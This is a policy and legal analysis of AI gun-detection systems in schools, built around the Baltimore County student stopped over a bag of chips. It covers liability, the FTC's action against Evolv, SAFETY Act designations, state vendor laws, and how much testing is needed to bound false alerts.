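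Even a justified stop can become an arrest, which requires stronger evidence called probable cause, if the police use more force than the situation warrants. Maryland's highest court has accepted handcuffs during a brief stop when officers reasonably feared a weapon, as in In re David S. (2002). In Longshore v. State (2007), it treated handcuffing a cooperative man as an arrest because the officers had no reason to fear a weapon. The report of a gun favors the police on this point, at least for the time before they had searched Allen.

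### The three friends

Nobody had reported that Ogbeide, Thompson or Winfield was armed. If the complaint is accurate, officers handcuffed and searched them without waiting to see whether Allen had a gun, and apparently had no reason to suspect them except that they were standing with him.

The Supreme Court rejected this kind of reasoning in Ybarra v. Illinois in 1979. Police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for drugs, and they also frisked the customers. The Court ruled that being near a suspect does not by itself justify a search. In United States v. Black in 2013, the Fourth Circuit applied a similar principle to a group of men in Charlotte, North Carolina. One was openly carrying a gun, as state law allowed, and the police detained the rest. The court ruled that his gun gave the police no reason to suspect his companions. That precedent helps the friends, but a Maryland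 state court does not have to follow it, and a gun at a school, unlike the one in Black, would be illegal.

The police have a better argument about safety than about suspicion. An armed person can hand a gun to a friend or drop it into a nearby bag. If officers find four people close together, they may reasonably tell all four to keep still with their hands visible while officers find out who has the weapon. Courts have allowed similar control over bystanders, such as ordering passengers out of a car during a traffic stop.

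That argument supports a brief order to stay put much better than it supports handcuffs and backpack searches. The argument also depends on what the officers had been told. The screenshot would have shown them which boy to approach, but if they had only heard about "a suspicious person with a weapon", they may not have known which of the four it was. Vague information would make it easier to justify keeping all four in place, but would weaken the case for searching any one of them. If a report had a 20% chance of being right and could have referred to any of the four, the average chance for each boy would be 5%.

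The alert concerned a bag in one student's hand, but an officer's explanation at the scene suggests that the police treated the boys as a group. According to Hoodline's *Baltimore student mistakenly confronted by police* (2025), the officer told the boys that the cameras had reacted to "the way you guys were eating chips".

The students' lawyers argue in their web page *Omnilert* that an AI alert alone should never justify a stop, and that police should not detain students just for being near someone in an alert. Existing law supports the second claim much more strongly than the first. Most judges would probably accept a stop based on a clear picture of a student holding a pistol, if a trained reviewer who knows the school had confirmed it. On the facts now public, the searches of the three friends look harder to defend than the stop of Allen.

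### Why officers may have acted unlawfully and still owe nothing

Qualified immunity protects officials from damages under section 1983 unless earlier rulings had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Because there is almost no case law on AI gun alerts, the officers can argue that no ruling required them to distrust one. The students will probably frame the issue more broadly, since courts have long required individual suspicion regardless of the technology involved. The friends again have the advantage, because Ybarra had been decided 46 years before the police searched them.

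In E.W. v. Dolgos, a 2018 Maryland case, the Fourth Circuit ruled that a school resource officer had used excessive force by handcuffing a calm ten-year-old girl, but it granted the officer qualified immunity because earlier cases had not made the rule clear enough. The ruling put later officers on notice, although nobody had reported that the girl had a gun.

The claims under Maryland's constitution may be more valuable to the students than the federal ones. Maryland courts do not allow qualified immunity against such claims, and they hold local governments responsible when employees violate the state constitution on the job. On the federal claims, brought under section 1983, the county is liable only if its own policy, custom or deliberate failure to train caused the violation. The school board has a further defense to the federal claims, because courts often treat Maryland school boards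 as state agencies, which people can't sue for damages under section 1983.

Maryland law also generally shields individual school employees from personal liability for ordinary negligence in their work, but not for malice or gross negligence. To recover from Smith personally, the students may therefore have to show that she was reckless, not just that she overlooked a message.

The complaint quotes a text she allegedly sent to staff and administrators afterwards, with four emojis crying with laughter: "No worries. SRO had patrol car roll through. It was a bag of chips." The text is weak evidence of recklessness because it does not show what she knew when she sent the screenshot, though a jury might find it callous. She may not even have known yet what the officers had done, since she mentioned only one patrol car rolling through.

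### Dividing responsibility among the company, the school and the police

Omnilert can argue that other people's decisions, not its alert, brought the police. An account by Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, supports part of this defense. According to that account, the safety department followed protocol and did not call the police, and Smith then contacted the resource officer independently. Omnilert can fairly object to paying for a response that its customer had already decided was unnecessary.

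Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, said that the students must prove a direct link between the product and their injuries, but that what school officials and police did after the alert does not "necessarily erase" Omnilert's own negligence (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). Courts usually ask whether the later conduct was foreseeable. A company that sells gun alerts expects people to call the police because of them, and it should expect some recipients to act in a hurry.

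The cancellation is Omnilert's best evidence that the link was broken, but the inspector general found that users looking at an alert on a phone could overlook it. If Omnilert designed the messages that way, its design made Smith's mistake more likely. The company could blame the district for texting alerts to so many people, and the contract and setup records may show who chose that arrangement. A federal law that limits liability for some antiterrorism products could also affect the claim.

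The complaint's allegation that Omnilert patented the system "barely a year before it was deployed" in the county adds little to the students' case by itself. A new product can be well tested, and patent examiners do not assess whether it is safe in a school. Evidence that Omnilert knew how often its reviewers approved harmless objects would be much more damaging. The man injured at Antioch also accuses Omnilert of overstating what its product can do, though his case concerns a gun it missed.

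Under Maryland law, several defendants who cause the same injury can each owe the full amount, and the one who pays can seek contributions from the others. Maryland generally divides those contributions equally, regardless of who was more at fault. If Omnilert, Smith and a police officer were all liable for the same $300,000 injury, each would normally bear $100,000. Caps on some claims against local governments could leave Omnilert paying more.

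The students may find it harder to win an order stopping the county from using the system than to win damages for the past stop, because such an order usually requires a threat of future harm. In City of Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that a man whom police had choked could not get a federal order against chokeholds because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. The county could argue that one false alert in 2025 does not show that the students are likely to be stopped again, especially those who have left Kenwood. Any who are still enrolled have a stronger case because, according to the complaint, the school still uses Omnilert's software.

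## What public bodies have checked so far: the Evolv order and the SAFETY Act

No federal agency has to approve a gun detector before a school buys it, but two have examined companies in this market for other reasons. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case in 2024 against Evolv, a Massachusetts company that sells walk-through scanners. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviews some security products, including Omnilert's camera software, to decide whether to limit their sellers' liability after a terrorist attack.

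### The FTC's complaint against Evolv

When the FTC filed its complaint on November 26, 2024, Evolv had scanners in more than 800 schools in 40 states. The company advertised its main product, Express, as an improvement on metal detectors because people could walk through it without emptying their pockets. The FTC challenged Evolv's claims that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than a metal detector, raise fewer false alarms, and cut labor costs by 70%.

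Some of the evidence came from schools. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reported that a scanner in Utica missed the knife used in a stabbing, and that the false alarm rate reached 50% after the district raised the sensitivity. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* reported that the FTC also described a scanner that missed an off-duty police officer's gun but set off an alarm for a student's lunchbox. In 2023 Evolv added a more sensitive setting to find more knives, but conceded that the setting would still miss some, raise more false alarms and might require more staff. Evolv also advised schools to install conveyor belts so staff could divert harmless items by hand, which made the system more like the metal detectors it was meant to improve on.

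Staff can cost more than the scanners. The Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year scanner lease, or $70,000 a year, and another $250,000 a year for staff to run the scanners, according to KSL. The district considers the scanners an effective deterrent and says that students have brought fewer weapons since they were installed, though it cannot count the weapons the scanners missed.

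The complaint also accused Evolv of misrepresenting a 2021 test of Express by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security at an Ohio soccer stadium. Evolv promoted the results as "third party validation" by a fully independent organization. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarizes the allegation that Evolv did not disclose helping to design the test, working with the center to remove negative findings from the report, or sponsoring lunches at the center's conferences.

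The report had a 25-page public version and a 52-page confidential one, according to WMAR's *Weapons detection system eyed by Baltimore City Schools accused of over-promising*. IPVM, a surveillance industry research group, obtained the longer version through a records request and found that Express had missed 42% of knives. The public version omitted that result. Evolv denied removing negative information and said it kept some details private so that attackers could not use them. That is a reasonable ground for withholding a scanner's exact weak points, but a buyer could hardly judge the product without knowing how often it missed knives. The center said that nobody should treat its results as validation, and that a scanner configured for a sports event would not perform the same way in a school.

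### What the order required, and what it left open

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a federal magistrate judge signed the agreed order on December 5, 2024. The order is attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). It lets Evolv make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labor costs or test results only if the claims are not misleading and Evolv already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Such evidence must come from objective work by qualified people, using methods that experts in the field accept. The rule applies to every product Evolv sells, not just Express.

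Evolv also had to let schools cancel contracts signed between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023, unless the school had run a pilot of at least 30 days before signing, bought 15 or more scanners, or deployed additional scanners more than 45 days after it started using them. The exclusions make some sense, since those customers had more chance to learn how the scanners performed. Schools that canceled owed nothing further but got no refund of earlier payments. Evolv estimated that the offer could affect about 237 scanners, or 4% of those in use, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*.

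All five commissioners voted to bring the case, but they disagreed about the right to cancel. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that this right rewrote existing contracts, which the FTC had no authority to do under the provision it was using. Ferguson replied that the order only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments under contracts it had won through deception, though he thought this was at "the very edge" of the agency's power. If Holyoak is right, the FTC would have difficulty getting the same remedy from a company that refused to settle.

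An Evolv spokeswoman later told The Baltimore Sun that the FTC had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products, Parker and Pryce reported. The case was formally about advertising, so no court ruled on how well Express works. But the complaint alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity, which amounts to a challenge to its efficacy.

The order set no minimum accuracy and did not require Evolv to test its scanners in schools before selling them. A company that made no accuracy claims could comply with the same terms while selling a poor detector. The order binds only Evolv, but the ban on deceptive advertising it enforces applies to other vendors too. ZeroEyes has claimed that human review "ensures zero false positives", and the FTC could ask the company for evidence.

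### Baltimore City's scanners

Baltimore City, whose school system is separate from Baltimore County's, tried Evolv's scanners in six high schools in spring 2023. According to WMAR, staff found a real weapon in less than 1% of alarms, and Chromebooks kept setting the scanners off. The schools then had students take their Chromebooks out of their bags before walking through. That probably reduced the false alarms, but it gave up one of the scanner's main selling points, that students can walk through without unpacking their bags.

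Lynette Washington, the school system's chief operating officer, said Evolv had been "very transparent" about the limitations. The school board approved the purchase in February 2024. The four-year contract costs $5.5 million and covers 53 scanners in 27 high schools, according to WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school*. Because the board bought the scanners after June 2023, the city's schools could not use the FTC's cancellation offer.

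School officials later gave a clearer idea of how often the scanners went off. During a pilot, they said, about 14,000 people came through each morning and about 30% triggered an alert:

14,000 × 30% = 4,200 alerts each morning

If the figure comes from the original pilot, each of the six schools would have had more than 2,300 people a morning, so it may describe a later or larger trial. Most alerts were for glasses cases, laptops and water bottles. At 30 seconds each, checking 4,200 alerts would take 35 staff hours every morning.

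The rate was much lower in the New York subway, where police tried the scanners in 2024. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or 4.3%. The scanners also found 12 knives and no guns, so about 9% of the alarms were for real weapons. Laptops may explain much of the difference, since nearly every student carries one, but different sensitivity settings could also have caused it. Either way, Baltimore City could not have predicted its own false alarm rate from the subway's.

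### A Wi-Fi sensor at Hempfield Area High School

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested a newer kind of sensor in 2026. Wi-AI, made by the Carnegie Mellon University spinout CurvePoint, uses small devices near the entrances instead of cameras. The devices measure how people and their belongings change the path of radio waves, and software searches those changes for patterns associated with weapons. The system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

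The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI the school's main security system. Superintendent Mark Holtzman said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield had been a test site, not a working installation.

Even 95% would have been a poor target. Suppose that 1,500 students enter a school each morning, that one of them brings a gun once in a 180-day year, and that the sensor is wrong about 5% of the students without guns:

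1,500 × 5% = 75 false alarms a day, or about 13,500 a year

A sensor that never raised an alarm would be useless, but it would still be more than 99.999% accurate, because its only error in those 270,000 entries would be missing the one gun. Accuracy combines missed guns and false alarms into one number, and because nearly all students are unarmed, that number depends mostly on how often the sensor raises false alarms.

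Hempfield handled the trial well in other respects. It kept using its OpenGate walk-through detectors, so students did not depend on the experimental sensor, and it will get its money back because it never put Wi-AI into full service. Holtzman said the district was open to testing the technology again. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reports that the district had announced in September 2026 that it was also buying OpenGate detectors for its five elementary schools, for $121,000 from a federal grant.

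### Which of these findings apply to cameras

The error rates for Evolv's Express scanners do not apply to Omnilert's camera-based detection, because scanners and cameras react to different things. A Chromebook in a backpack can set off Express, but a camera cannot see it.

Because guns are rare, a typical alarm was far from a reliable sign of danger with the cameras as well as the scanners. In Baltimore City, fewer than 1% of scanner alarms involved a weapon, and in Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of the camera alerts that Omnilert forwarded required a call to the police. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because Omnilert had already dismissed most of the false detections in the county, while the city's figure covers alarms before anyone had looked in a bag.

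A false alarm from a scanner is also easier to resolve than one from a camera, because the student is standing at the entrance and a staff member can open the bag. The search is intrusive, and 4,200 a morning is a lot, but each one usually takes less than a minute and needs no police. A camera may flag someone across a parking lot whom no staff member can reach quickly. Camera alerts can therefore do far more harm than scanner alarms with the same precision, even if they are much rarer.

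The dispute over Evolv's stadium test is directly relevant to camera vendors. Academic detectors lost much of their accuracy on footage from unfamiliar cameras, so a good result at one site would be weak evidence of accuracy at another, even if the vendor had no part in the test.

### What the SAFETY Act protects

Congress passed the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act, or SAFETY Act, in 2002. It is meant to encourage companies to develop and sell antiterrorism products by limiting what they could owe if a product fails in an attack, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*. A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and explains how its product qualifies.

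DHS can grant two main levels of protection, designation and certification. Designation caps the seller's liability at an amount of insurance DHS sets. According to DHS, victims can sue only in federal court and cannot collect punitive damages, and payments from other sources reduce what they can recover. Designation usually lasts five years.

Courts also presume that the seller of a certified product can use the government contractor defense, which normally protects companies that build equipment to federal specifications. A victim can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it gave DHS information about the product.

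DHS also offers a developmental designation for products that need more evidence. Its *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations* explains that the designation protects a seller for up to about three years during trials that collect "additional efficacy data". A school that buys a product at this stage may be helping to test whether it works.

The protection covers only claims that arise from an act of terrorism. Under the statute, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that the event meets the legal definition, which requires an unlawful act using a weapon or other method intended to cause mass injury or loss. The definition doesn't mention political motives, so a school shooting might qualify, but a false alarm over a bag of chips could not. The Act is therefore very unlikely to help Omnilert or Baltimore County against any claims by the Kenwood students, and a district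 that chooses a designated product gets no protection from a lawsuit over a mistaken dispatch.

### Does DHS assess false alarms?

The *SAFETY Act Fact Sheet* (2012) lists seven criteria for designation:

| Subject | What DHS considers |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Earlier use by the federal government, or proof that the product is useful and effective |
| | Studies of how well it could reduce the risk of harm |
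| | Whether it helps to defend against terrorism |
| Availability | Whether it is ready for immediate use |
| Need | How much risk the public would face without it |
| Liability | Whether the seller could face enormous claims from third parties |
| | Whether the seller would probably hold it back without protection |

None of the criteria mentions false alarms or what the police do after an alert. DHS could still consider false alarms when it judges whether a product is effective, and an airport screening device that stopped every passenger would presumably fail. But a gun detector could meet the criteria by helping defend against terrorism, even if most of its alerts were false.

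Certification gives DHS a better opportunity than designation to examine the danger of false alarms. Before granting it, the department must review the product's design and determine whether the product performs as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. The safety review could reasonably consider false alarms that send armed officers to children holding snacks. ZeroEyes and Omnilert have both announced designation but not certification.

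Outsiders cannot easily check what DHS asked either company. DHS's regulation implementing the Act, *6 C.F.R. Part 25*, protects companies' submissions as "SAFETY Act Confidential Information," and DHS publishes only a short description of each product. Omnilert's entry in DHS's *Approved Technologies* covers the software, customer training and technical support, and includes the statement "Alerts are verified by Seller-trained individuals." It does not mention error rates, cancellation messages or calls to the police.

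Some other entries exclude what happens after an alert. DHS said its approval for a company that provides bomb-sniffing dogs excludes clients' emergency procedures and what they do after a dog reacts to an object. For one device that screens people, DHS leaves the customer to decide whether an anomaly is a threat. These exclusions are sensible for a law about sellers' liability, since a seller has little control over its customers. But at Kenwood, many of the failures that brought the police happened after the alert reached the customer.

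### Which gun detection companies have this status

| Product | Status | Term |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroEyes | Designation, by the company's account | Until mid-2029 |
| Omnilert Gun Detect | On DHS's approved list; designation, by the company's account | March 2025 to March 2030 |
| IntelliSee | On DHS's approved list, which does not give the level | November 2025 to January 2031 |
| VOLT AI | Developmental designation | July 2025 to July 2028 |
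| ROC Watch | Developmental designation | July 2026 to June 2029 |

The ZeroEyes date comes from Security Systems News' *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act Designation*, and the IntelliSee date comes from DHS. ROC Watch detects faces as well as guns.

Evolv also sells eXpedite, an X-ray machine for bags, which DHS approved on January 7, 2025, a month after the judge signed the FTC's order. Its description listed schools among the intended users. The approval did not necessarily contradict the FTC's complaint, which concerned a different machine. Still, a school official who knew only about the approval would not have known that another agency had just accused the company of misleading schools.

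### How a liability shield became a mark of quality

ZeroEyes' *What Should You Expect From Our Gun Detection Technology?* calls SAFETY Act designation "the best validation metric in the industry" and says that DHS examines how a vendor builds its software, collects its data and manages its deployments. When Omnilert (2025) announced its own designation, it said that only effective products receive such recognition.

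These claims are partly fair. DHS does consider effectiveness, and a company with no working product would probably not get through the process. But a metric should let buyers compare products, and a school cannot learn from the designation how often the software misses a gun or flags a phone. Omnilert received its designation two months after its software failed to report the gun at Antioch and seven months before its reviewers approved the image from Kenwood.

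The developmental status can rest on little evidence. When ZeroEyes received it in 2022, the company said DHS had considered the company's testing and deployment plans and customer testimonials. ZeroEyes also said the status allowed "risk-free deployments". The phrase could only refer to the risk of being sued after a terrorist attack, since the students on camera faced the same risk of a false alert as before.

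Dave McWhorter, a consultant and former deputy project leader of DHS's SAFETY Act program, also helped ZeroEyes with its full designation. He then called the award a testament to the platform's reliability. Hiring someone who knows the process is not improper, but praise from a paid adviser is not independent evidence.

Sam Alaimo of ZeroEyes described the legal effect more accurately in Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*, saying that the designation limits liability for clients and schools "if there's some sort of act related to terrorism". The commercial effect can be larger. Robotic Assistance Devices, a competitor, said when announcing its own application that success would challenge ZeroEyes's "monopoly position" in the designation and expand its potential market, according to SecurityInformed.

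### State laws written around one vendor

Some states made the designation a condition for public money. Under a 2024 Kansas bill offering schools up to $5 million, the software also had to be patented, be in use in at least 30 states, and detect three broad classes of firearm with at least 300 subclasses and 2,000 "permutations". Lieb and Hanna (2024) reported in *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states* that only ZeroEyes met all the conditions, and that it had promoted them to the lawmakers. An earlier draft of the bill named the company, and the final version removed the name but kept the criteria.

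Kristey Williams, a Republican who chaired the House committee, said student safety could not wait for ordinary competitive bidding and she saw no alternative product. Alaimo denied that the company paid legislators to write it into bills and said the legislators were "doing their homework". Mark Franken of Omnilert asked the governor's office to veto the criteria, which he considered anticompetitive.

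The criteria were also a poor test of quality. A list of 2,000 kinds of guns shows how varied the targets are, but not how often the software finds them or what else it mistakes for them. Being in 30 states is evidence of sales, not accuracy. ZeroEyes had given lawmakers a live demonstration, shown them real images of guns, and said that its alerts had led directly to about a dozen arrests in 2023, but none of this would have shown them how many false alerts to expect.

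Lieb and Hanna found that ZeroEyes also appeared to be the only company that qualified under laws Michigan and Utah passed in 2023 and bills that passed in Florida and Iowa in 2024. Missouri's legislature approved $2.5 million in matching grants for software with the DHS designation. Iowa amended its bill to give other companies until July 1, 2025, to obtain the designation. Ross Wilburn, a Democratic state representative, objected that Congress had created the designation to encourage new technology, not to favor one seller.

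Omnilert got its designation three months before Iowa's deadline, so more companies can now meet the DHS condition. This makes bidding more competitive but does not raise the standard, because the condition still doesn't require vendors to disclose their error rates.

Jason Stoddard, the Maryland safety director who criticized the Kansas bill, called AI weapons detection "absolutely wonderful" but doubted that it was the priority for 95% of schools. He said that reserving money for one product leaves less for door locks, communications and staff. Florida lawmakers spent about $929,000 to put ZeroEyes in the schools of two counties.

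Kansas committed more money in January 2026, when Attorney General Kris Kobach opened a $10 million grant program to install ZeroEyes in schools, according to Kansas City Defender's *Eight Police Cars Swarm a Black Teen, Guns Drawn*. The article says the company had lobbied the legislature for two years.

Colorado passed a broader law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law covers decisions such as whether to hire or admit someone, and a gun alert probably doesn't count as one. In May 2026 the state senate passed a bill that would remove the law's requirements for risk management programs and impact assessments, the Kansas City Defender reported.

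### The Baltimore City Council hearing

In January 2026 the Baltimore City Council's public safety committee questioned school officials about the Evolv contract. Councilman Mark Conway, the committee's chair, had called for hearings after the Kenwood stop. The school board had approved the contract in a single vote on nine items without public input, and Conway's spokesman said it "went through like a breeze", according to Parker and Pryce.

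The school officials testified that they used the scanners only at entrances and did not use facial recognition. The scanners had found no guns in the previous school year and one BB gun so far in the current one. The scanners could still be useful, because students who know about them may leave their guns at home. Nobody can tell from these results whether that happened, since a school where nobody ever brought a gun would report the same number.

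Conway said the additional layers of security made him feel confident that the schools were safe. But he was concerned that the city might have overpaid for a "slightly more sophisticated metal detection system", since its schools did not use AI to identify the type of weapon. The price is $5.5 million for 53 scanners, or about $104,000 each over four years, close to what other Maryland districts reported for scanners with AI.

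He pointed out that the school system had bought the scanners before the FTC acted. That only partly excuses the board, because fewer than 1% of alarms in the schools' own pilot had involved a weapon, and IPVM had already published its criticisms before the vote.

Conway also blamed the federal government for leaving cities to examine complex systems "without the tools, authority, or federal support that meaningful oversight requires", Kansas City Defender reported. The council had little authority because the school system signs its own contracts. Conway's spokesman argued that the city could still regulate products that affect public safety, or decide whether a company may do business in Baltimore.

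## What assurance standards should require

A school district can install a gun detector before anyone has measured how often it will send police to the wrong person. Assurance is independently checkable evidence that a system and the procedures around it are safe enough for a stated use. Lawyers, school-safety officials and campaigners have proposed what districts should demand, and some think schools shouldn't buy the software at all.

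### The students' lawyers' recommendations

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has published the most detailed proposals. Its recommendations closely match the failures it alleges in the Kenwood students' lawsuit, but most would make sense even if the students lost.

The committee wants districts to test whether a system works as advertised before they buy it, examine the risk of racial bias, and consider whether spending the money elsewhere would help students more. A district that goes ahead should monitor the system's errors and its effects on students.

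Before anyone uses an alert to summon police, school officials should look at the underlying evidence and confirm that it shows a firearm. This would rule out ZeroEyes's standard arrangement, which notifies the local 911 center without waiting for the school. Baltimore County's reviewers took at most two minutes at Kenwood, but even two minutes could cost lives in a real attack. Someone also has to be on duty. One Maryland district told the Maryland Center for School Safety that a full-time employee costs it about $82,000 a year. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 employees working 40 hours each:

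4.2 × $82,000 = about $344,000 a year

A small district could share reviewers with its neighbors, or run the software only when a reviewer is available.

The committee also wants staff to learn about automation bias, but changing what the reviewer sees might work better than training. If school reviewers had to watch the clip and record a judgment before seeing the company's verdict, the verdict couldn't influence that first judgment. This would add a few seconds to each review.

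The committee's dispatch rules address what went wrong at Kenwood. The dispatch system should log cancellations automatically. Dispatchers should check an alert's status before sending officers and tell the officers when a call began with an AI alert. Nobody should override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree.

The school resource officer at Kenwood contacted the local precinct, so a cancellation shown only on a 911 center's screen might not have stopped the patrol cars. The check has to cover every way a report can reach officers, including a principal's text message.

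A dispatcher can check an alert's status in seconds if it appears on a screen, but checking could take much longer if the dispatcher has to phone a safety office where nobody answers. A time limit would reduce the risk of delay. For example, officers could set out after 30 seconds without an answer while the dispatcher kept trying. At Kenwood, six minutes would have been long enough to turn the cars around.

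The rule on overriding cancellations needs an exception for new evidence. If a teacher sees a gun in someone's hand five minutes after a cancellation, her 911 call is a new report, and she shouldn't need anyone's agreement to make it.

The committee recommends training officers to decide whether there is reasonable suspicion of each person they stop, and to intervene when colleagues violate someone's rights. Its rule against stops based on an AI alert alone is easier to defend if a school official's confirmation counts as additional evidence.

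The committee wants families, students and educators to help decide whether and how a district uses these systems. Districts should make someone responsible for enforcing the procedures and publish errors and outcomes. The committee also supports a proposed AI Civil Rights Act, which would make covered private companies assess the civil rights risks of their products before deployment. The bill would not govern schools or police departments, where most of the failures after the Kenwood alert occurred.

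### Proposals from vendors, officials and opponents

Vendors mostly point to safeguards they already sell, such as human review, and leave any other changes to their customers. Baltimore County and its police department have focused on retraining.

The Maryland Center for School Safety reported that several people usually receive and follow up each alert "for redundancy". A district can shorten its list of recipients and keep that redundancy if those who remain have authority to confirm or cancel alerts.

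The center advises that training for weapon detection systems in general should cover the full process from the alert to its resolution, but the sessions that districts described lasted between one hour and one day. A short session can teach someone which button to press, but it leaves little time to practice handling a doubtful image or a late cancellation.

The law behind the Maryland Center for School Safety's study requires the center to request "any available assessment" of the technologies. The center planned to gather formal evaluations of their effectiveness, bias and privacy for a final report due on December 1, 2026. If nobody has tested the technologies, the center will have little to gather, so a stronger law would also fund testing.

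Others would prefer schools to avoid the technology. *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025), an opinion essay in Education Week, argues that AI security should ideally be a last resort, after more counselors and support staff. An essay in Baltimore Beat says that AI surveillance "should have no place in public education" and calls for a ban on high-risk uses, similar to New York's ban on facial recognition in schools. The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, wants Baltimore County to spend less on surveillance and more on restorative practices, in which students discuss conflicts and repair the harm. If Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union is right that such systems cannot prevent a school shooting, no procedures could make them worth buying.

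The opponents' best argument is that nobody has shown the cameras prevent attacks, while the harm from false alerts is well documented. The Maryland center cites national research that found no consistent reduction in threats or fights, but that finding comes from a review of metal detectors and is weak evidence about cameras.

The alternatives have limits too. The $560,000 that Baltimore County allocates annually for Omnilert's monitoring would pay for about seven employees at $82,000 each, or one for every 24 schools. The research that the Public Justice Center cites for restorative practices shows fewer suspensions, which is not evidence that they prevent shootings. But counselors help students with many problems besides violence, and hiring one doesn't create a new source of false gun reports. A district should therefore compare the software with other uses of the money, and may decide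 not to buy it.

### Which technical standards could apply

The most relevant technical standard is IEC 62676-6, part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications*. Published in February 2026, IEC 62676-6 is for testing and grading software that analyzes live video. Testers can run the software on footage with known correct answers and compare its alarms with them. The standard defines degrees of difficulty for conditions such as night, poor light, a shaking camera and a partly hidden object.

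The standard's named scenarios include intrusion, loitering, crossing a line and leaving an object behind. None is for weapons, although a tester might adapt the one for classifying objects. The standard therefore offers a method for testing gun detectors but apparently sets no limit on false gun alerts. European countries must adopt it as a national standard by April 30, 2027, according to the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026). An American school district would have to require it by contract.

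TMA-AVS-01 is a scoring system for alarm calls. The Monitoring Association, an American trade group, developed it with the security industry and public safety agencies to help police decide which calls to answer first. The Monitoring Association's *TMA-AVS-01 Standard for Public Safety* lists five levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No call for service |
| 1 | Call with little or no additional information |
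| 2 | Confirmed or highly probable human presence, intent unknown |
| 3 | Confirmed threat to property |
| 4 | Confirmed threat to life |

The levels in The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* (2024) suit a burglar alarm in an empty warehouse better than a camera at a school. The standard describes the subject as "unauthorized human activity", but students are authorized to be at school. It has no level for an object that might be a gun. Level 2 would fit nearly every picture of a student, and Level 4 requires a confirmed threat.

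The trade magazine SDM suggested that software that recognizes a drawn weapon could send the alarm to an operator as an initial Level 4, the highest level. The operator would then make the final assessment before contacting the emergency center. Starting at Level 4 invites automation bias, because the operator has to justify lowering the level. The software could instead send the alert without a preassigned level.

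UL 827 applies to the stations where companies monitor their customers' alarms. It covers the stations' operations, including the building, backup power, equipment and staffing. A station could meet the standard even if its reviewers mistook other objects, such as clarinets, for rifles.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. The framework describes how to assign responsibility for risks and how to identify, measure and respond to them. Each organization decides how much risk to accept, so a school district that used the framework would still have to choose its own limit on false alerts.

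None of the four appears to set a maximum rate of false gun alerts. A vendor could truthfully claim to follow all of them without telling a school how often its alerts are likely to bring police.

### How much testing a low false alert rate requires

Suppose that false alerts occur independently, at an average rate of λ per camera-hour. The chance of seeing none in n camera-hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

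e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = about 3 ÷ n

A district with 7,000 cameras that run for 2,000 hours a year accumulates 14 million camera-hours annually. To show that it would have fewer than one false alert a year, it would need:

3 × 14 million = 42 million camera-hours without a false alert

That is three years of operation across the whole district. One false alert during the test would raise the requirement to about 66 million camera-hours, or nearly five years.

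A typical pilot is far too small to establish such a rate. Thirty cameras running ten hours a day for 20 school days produce 6,000 camera-hours. Even if the pilot produced no false alerts, the true rate could still be as high as one in 2,000 camera-hours, or 7,000 false alerts a year across the district.

Baltimore County's experience suggests that a pilot could easily mislead a buyer. Omnilert forwarded "thousands" of alerts to the county over two years. At the low end, that would be 1,000 a year, or one for every 14,000 camera-hours. If nearly all of them were false, a pilot of 6,000 camera-hours would have about a 65% chance of producing no false alerts. At that rate, the whole district would have had about five alerts each school day and could have discovered the problem in a week.

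Testing can therefore reject a poor system much faster than it can prove that a good one is safe. Districts could save time by pooling their results. Ten districts of this size would accumulate 42 million camera-hours in less than four months, though good results elsewhere wouldn't rule out a badly placed camera in one district. Vendors could also avoid the wait by running the software on recorded video. That would test the company's reviewers only if they judged the resulting images under normal working conditions.

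The calculation assumes that the system stays the same. If the vendor updates the detector after two years, the earlier camera-hours are evidence about a different product. Districts can't wait three years after every update, so they need a quick repeat of the staged tests and close monitoring afterwards.

The limit of one a year makes most sense for mistaken dispatches, since a district can tolerate some false alerts if its reviewers cancel them reliably. Proving that a system meets the limit would take just as long for dispatches as for alerts. No district can know in advance that mistaken dispatches will be this rare, so its first years of use are effectively part of the test. Families should know this when they help decide whether to buy the system.

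### Testing whether the system finds guns

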